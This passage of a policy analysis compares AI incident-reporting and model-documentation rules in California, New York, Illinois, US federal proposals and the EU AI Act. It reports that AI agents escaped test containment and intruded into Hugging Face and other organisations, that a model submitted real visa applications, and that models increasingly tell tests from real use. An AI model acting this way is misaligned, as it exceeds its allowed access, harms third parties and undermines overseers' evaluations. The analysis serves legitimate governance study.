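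In September OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had been practising on a copy of a government form when the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that the department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

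California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) refers to the AI industry's compliance with California laws in general and does not mention SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information, and that it had already notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Singh reports that the Federal Trade Commission is examining several AI developers, and that a group of 15 states led by Iowa is seeking information from OpenAI.

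A subpoena can force a company to hand over far more information than SB 53's short incident report contains. But an attorney general has to know about an event before investigating it, and in this case Bonta could learn of it from two public announcements that the law did not require.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after the Governor signed it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise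 that organisation's confidential information. The definition depends on what a model's conduct could do and does not require injury or $1 billion of damage, so the intrusion into Hugging Face would almost certainly have met it.

Some observers suspected a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems. He argued that the new duties could form a "moat" around established developers, because OpenAI could afford the extra staff and monitoring while smaller rivals might struggle. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. A year earlier, when it was lobbying for fewer state requirements, OpenAI itself had told the Governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

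How much a monitoring duty would shield incumbents from competition would depend on which developers it covered. SB 53's incident duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, so a monitoring duty with the same scope could reach a start-up. But few start-ups train models large enough to qualify. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, although analysts expected more than 200 by 2030. The Legislature could also limit the duty to large developers, as it did with safety frameworks. The suspicion is therefore a better argument for drafting the duty carefully than for rejecting it.

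OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and no amendment to SB 53's incident definition appears to have passed. In September, California adopted two laws on AI auditing, neither of which governs incident reporting. One creates a framework for independent audits and the other a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. When The Next Web reported on the request, OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if the law stayed the same.

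### Faster deadlines in New York, similar triggers in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq (2026) describes its reporting rules, which the table compares with California's.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the period begins | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has |
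| Deadline where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours, plus the ordinary report |
| First anonymised report by the state | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

When New York's reporting period starts may matter as much as its shorter length. Suppose a developer's staff find strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 8 March. If the early signs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's report is due on 4 March. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so California's report could be due on 16 March, counting from the first signs, or as late as 23 March, counting from confirmation.

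But a short deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. New York's definition covers the same four kinds of incident as California's, and three of them also require harm. If the intrusion had happened after the RAISE Act took effect, OpenAI would have had much the same argument that it did not need to report. One advantage of New York's law is that the office that runs it can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident, while in California the Legislature would have to change the law.

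The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The law also requires developers to report incidents, and the state's emergency management agency will administer it in consultation with the attorney general, according to the accounting firm KPMG. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions, so Illinois probably has the same gap. The audits that Illinois requires might partly make up for this if auditors look at failures that were too small to report.

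The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The July intrusion supports the point about speed, but also shows that a transparency law can fall behind. California's legislators had to decide in 2025 which events the law would cover, and within a year a model had done something alarming that it did not clearly cover.

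### Whether federal law could replace the state rules

The federal government has tried several times to restrain state AI laws. The Senate rejected a moratorium on them in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Babwah Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). By June 2026 the order had not displaced the states' frontier AI laws, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

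An act of Congress is a more serious threat, because a valid federal law can override state law (pre-emption). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would move the frontier safety rules of all three states to the federal level, according to the office of one of its sponsors. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft package from which the bill came would override state laws on how companies build models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Congress has not passed the bill, but another sponsor said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December.

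Pre-emption would not necessarily weaken incident reporting. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers would apply even if no harm had occurred. Such a rule might have covered the July intrusion even though California's did not. The danger for the states is that Congress could override their laws and then adopt weaker rules, or let the federal rules go unenforced.

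Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a future federal reporting rule instead of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would also be breaking California law.

For now, federal policy is mostly voluntary, including the incident practices that federal agencies published in October. Hoefer reports that a new White House task force said that month that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. A binding law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects most strong AI bills to struggle to get either, but sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting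 to Congress could win enough support from both parties.

### What voluntary disclosure achieved

OpenAI's announcement had larger visible effects than any document SB 53 required in its first year. Other developers looked for similar failures and published some of what they found. State and federal officials opened investigations, and members of Congress cited the intrusion when they proposed new bills. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and paused some training, though it would have had reason to do both even if it had kept the incident secret.

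OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence that developers will disclose when they are free not to. Hugging Face had already publicly reported the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky. Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications is more encouraging, since the model had caused no reported damage. But it came about five months after the first applications, and Anthropic could decide when and how to describe them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have proven insufficient and wants mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate.

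The published cases don't show how common such incidents are. When KQED's article appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and Meta soon did too. Silence from other developers could mean that they had no failures, had not noticed them, or had chosen not to disclose them. A missing bias audit in New York City is ambiguous in the same way.

Suppose developer A has 10 containment failures in a year, notices 8 and publishes all 8, while developer B has 40, notices 10 and publishes 1. Readers would think A had the worse record, although B had four times as many failures. Customers who avoided A for this reason would be penalizing it for disclosing more.

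California's first annual report could make the problem worse by recording no critical safety incidents for a period in which at least three developers disclosed that models had escaped their control. That could happen if the Office of Emergency Services has received no reports that meet the definition. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend beyond frontier models, because people can now run capable AI agents on smaller models that anyone can download.

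Victims' reports could provide a partial check on developers' reports, as insurers' price files do for hospitals' files. SB 53 already lets members of the public report an incident, though the state has to review only developers' reports. But a victim may not know that the intruder was an AI model. Hugging Face did not know at first that the attack came from OpenAI's test. Even a broad duty to report would raise developer B's published total only from 1 to 10, because B does not know about the other 30. Finding those would take the kind of monitoring that OpenAI asked California to require.

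## Model documentation for customers and regulators in the European Union

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep detailed documents about their models and provide them on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Developers must also give a shorter set of documents to firms that build on their models. Apart from a summary of the training data, little of this information has to be public.

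### What Article 53 requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied to new models since August 2025, requires two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

Developers must write technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities that covers how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, but they hand it over only on request. They must also give downstream providers documentation that provides a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and helps those providers meet their own duties under the AI Act. Developers may protect their trade secrets in this downstream documentation.

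Downstream providers rely on model documentation much as paint companies rely on a supplier's safety data sheet. A firm that builds a CV-screening product on a general-purpose model is responsible for the product's risks but has not seen how the developer trained the model. A company that only gives its staff a chatbot is a customer but not a downstream provider, so Article 53 does not entitle it to any documents.

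Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both sets, unless the model is among the most capable ones.

### One form, three recipients

Many developers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's requirements. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the EU published it in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

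The Code combines both sets of documents in a single *Model Documentation Form*, with boxes beside each item to show who should receive it. The table applies some of its rules to a hypothetical model.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) | 73 billion | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Computing used for training | 2.4 × 10^25 operations | About 10^25 operations | Nothing |
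| Amount of training data | 32 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| Kinds of data source, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Main training steps and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

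The AI Office can get the most precise figures, but only by requesting them. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what is strictly necessary for the regulator's task. Downstream providers get less information but should receive it without asking. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A regulator could therefore check an old version of the form, whereas the public can no longer find some old versions of developers' safety frameworks.

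The form's fixed fields make it easier to compare two models than system cards with different layouts do. But the form has no field for test results. A downstream provider learns from it the maximum length of text that the model accepts, but not how often the model gets facts wrong or helps with a dangerous request. Article 53 still requires developers to explain a model's limitations, so a completed form may not be enough to comply. The Code lets downstream providers ask for further information they need to understand the model, but a small firm may not know what to ask for.

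Downstream providers also learn little from the form about influences from other models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "hidden heritage" for this problem, in which a firm that builds on a downloadable model cannot tell whether the model's safety behaviour comes from some other system. The form requires a developer that fine-tuned an existing model to name that model to both downstream providers and the authorities, but a developer that trained a new model on another model's output text has to name that other model only to the authorities.

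### Safety reports on the most capable models

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the European rules probably cover some capable models that law does not. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing the risks, and reporting incidents.

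Developers that follow the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a safety and security model report by the time the model goes on the European market. The report covers the risks they considered, the tests they ran, the safeguards they chose and any work by outside evaluators. Developers must also explain in it why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and update it if that reasoning no longer holds. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's transparency reports are public, but they need only summarise the risk assessments and their results.

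Developers therefore give their most detailed test results to the regulator, while the form for customers has no section for them. A European firm may learn more about a model's dangers from the report that California requires the developer to publish than from that form.

Even an honest model report can understate a danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Public bodies can check some claims by testing models themselves. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency received GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it in September 2026, and received Mythos 5 the same month, five months after Anthropic announced it.

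### Whether better documentation attracts users

Nobody appears to have published data on how downstream providers use the Article 53 documents. The closest large-scale evidence comes from model cards, the descriptions that developers post beside their models on Hugging Face. Most are voluntary, and most describe models far smaller than frontier models.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

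Popular models may have better cards because their developers have more resources, so Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The researchers then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that received no new card.

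They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. For the first 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. For the other 16, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after each batch and would have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could explain the difference between the batches. The study is therefore weak evidence that adding a card increases downloads.

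The average increase in downloads is even weaker evidence that people use what a card discloses. A new card may attract downloads because it makes the model easier to run, even if nobody reads about the model's limitations. If users did act on warnings, some models should lose downloads when their cards improve, and we can't tell from the average whether people moved from unsuitable models to suitable ones.

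Documentation has since become more common and, on average, longer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models on the site. The average card had about 436 words, up from 191 in Liang and colleagues' survey, but a few extremely long cards raised that average, and the median was about 238. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that about 74% of the models it examined had no evaluation information. It also found only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, so a customer can't treat a thorough card as a sign of a good model.

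A larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the least downloaded 80% to see which features go with popularity. The median card had 451 words in the first group and 234 in the second. But if you picked one model from each group at random, the popular one would have the longer card only about 65% of the time.

Popular models also had more code examples and more links to software and research papers. But the groups barely differed in how often developers had entered test results or named their training data in the site's standard data field. This suggests that users value instructions more than disclosures, although some developers may have put their results in the text of the card instead. Like Liang and colleagues' survey, the study doesn't show that the cards caused the popularity. It also excluded models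 with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of otherwise eligible models, so it offers little evidence about why most models go unnoticed.

Users who do look for test results have trouble comparing them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. And 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. If one developer reports 85% on a test and another reports 80%, a customer often cannot tell whether the gap comes from the models or only from the test conditions.

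### What public buyers did with suppliers' answers

Local governments in the United States provide better evidence on how organisations choose AI products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies, asks suppliers to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about their product. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed ten public officials and nine people from suppliers.

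Suppliers were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and none of the tests that suppliers reported used public data. Many suppliers saw the FactSheet as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable list.

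Officials said they wanted to judge a product's quality from the FactSheet, but it rarely contained enough information. They often relied on outside certificates instead, and asked further questions when answers were vague. One privacy specialist described a supplier that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. The FactSheet therefore affected purchasing mainly by prompting discussion. The interviews can't show whether any city rejected a product because of a FactSheet, and the participants may have cared more about documentation than most buyers do.

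Some suppliers could not answer the questions because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4, whose developer had not told them what data it used. Article 53 partly solves this problem for European suppliers, who should at least learn what kinds of data sources the developer used. They would still not receive the description of how the developer obtained and selected the data, which a city worried about bias might want most.

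### The Commission's first questions

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models directly, impose fines and, as a last resort, restrict a model's sale. Arab48 reports that the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies in late August, including Chinese ones. The Commission has not named the companies, and receiving questions does not imply that a company broke the law.

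In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that summer. OpenAI had intruded into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models broke into three organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

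KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

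These inquiries show that the AI Office can press a developer for more information after its first answer, which a customer or a campaign group cannot do. They are weaker evidence that the routine documents are useful, because the companies' public announcements came first. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company warned in its model report that a model might escape during a test.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

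OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act did not apply to the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act therefore does not cover models still in testing.

One possible reply came from a Commission official, who told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the plans gave Bloomberg another, that the escapes could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, supports the second reply because it requires developers to assess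 and reduce risks that arise from a model's development.

The choice between these arguments would affect later cases. Suppose two developers test equally dangerous models behind equally weak barriers. Both models escape, and one attacks a company in Lyon while the other attacks one in Texas and has no effect in Europe. On the official's argument, the Act would apply only to the first developer. On the second argument, it could apply to both, since the failure happened before either model escaped, but this reading narrows the research exemption further.

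The exemption may also cover some models in a test but not others. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, testing it was not pre-release research, even though OpenAI tested an unreleased model alongside it. The companies could challenge any decision in court, so a final answer may take years.

### How the fines compare

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 1,500 violations to reach the same total. Even a 1% chance of the full European fine would have an expected cost of $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for one violation.

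The €15 million figure matters for smaller developers because it is the higher of the two limits for any company with an annual turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of it.

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and it may never impose the maximum. It also faces political pressure against large fines, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. But the possibility of a large fine gives developers a much stronger financial reason to answer the AI Office carefully than to write a careful report for California. OpenAI dated its first European training data summaries only days before the Commission's powers began, which is consistent with this.

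### What confidentiality adds and removes

The Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive under Article 53. The same protection covers documents about models with systemic risk, according to the copy of the Act's text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. This should make developers more willing to give details. One supplier told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything a company discloses to an American public body may reach its competitors through a public records request. Other suppliers left their methods out of the FactSheet because those methods were their competitive advantage. Secrecy also keeps technical details from attackers, as it does with California's incident reports.

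Confidentiality does not guarantee full answers, though. If Euronews is right, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents it found inadequate, even though it did not plan to publish them. The office's power to ask again, backed by the threat of a large fine, may matter as much as confidentiality.

Because the documents are confidential, nobody outside the AI Office can check them. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI and Zhu's count of silent revisions both depended on published documents. American brokerage analysts also made more careful forecasts once their clients could read companies' filings. Developers lack this reason to be careful when their reports are confidential, so the reports' accuracy depends more on the AI Office having enough time and expertise to question them. The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, but it has to read answers from more than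 30 companies.

Outsiders also can't judge how well the AI Office does this work. The Commission has not named the companies it questioned in August, so a downstream provider may not know whether its supplier was among them or whether the answers were satisfactory. The AI Office could publish a list of the model reports it has received, with their dates and the sections developers left blank, without revealing what the reports contain. Customers would then know which gaps to ask their suppliers about.
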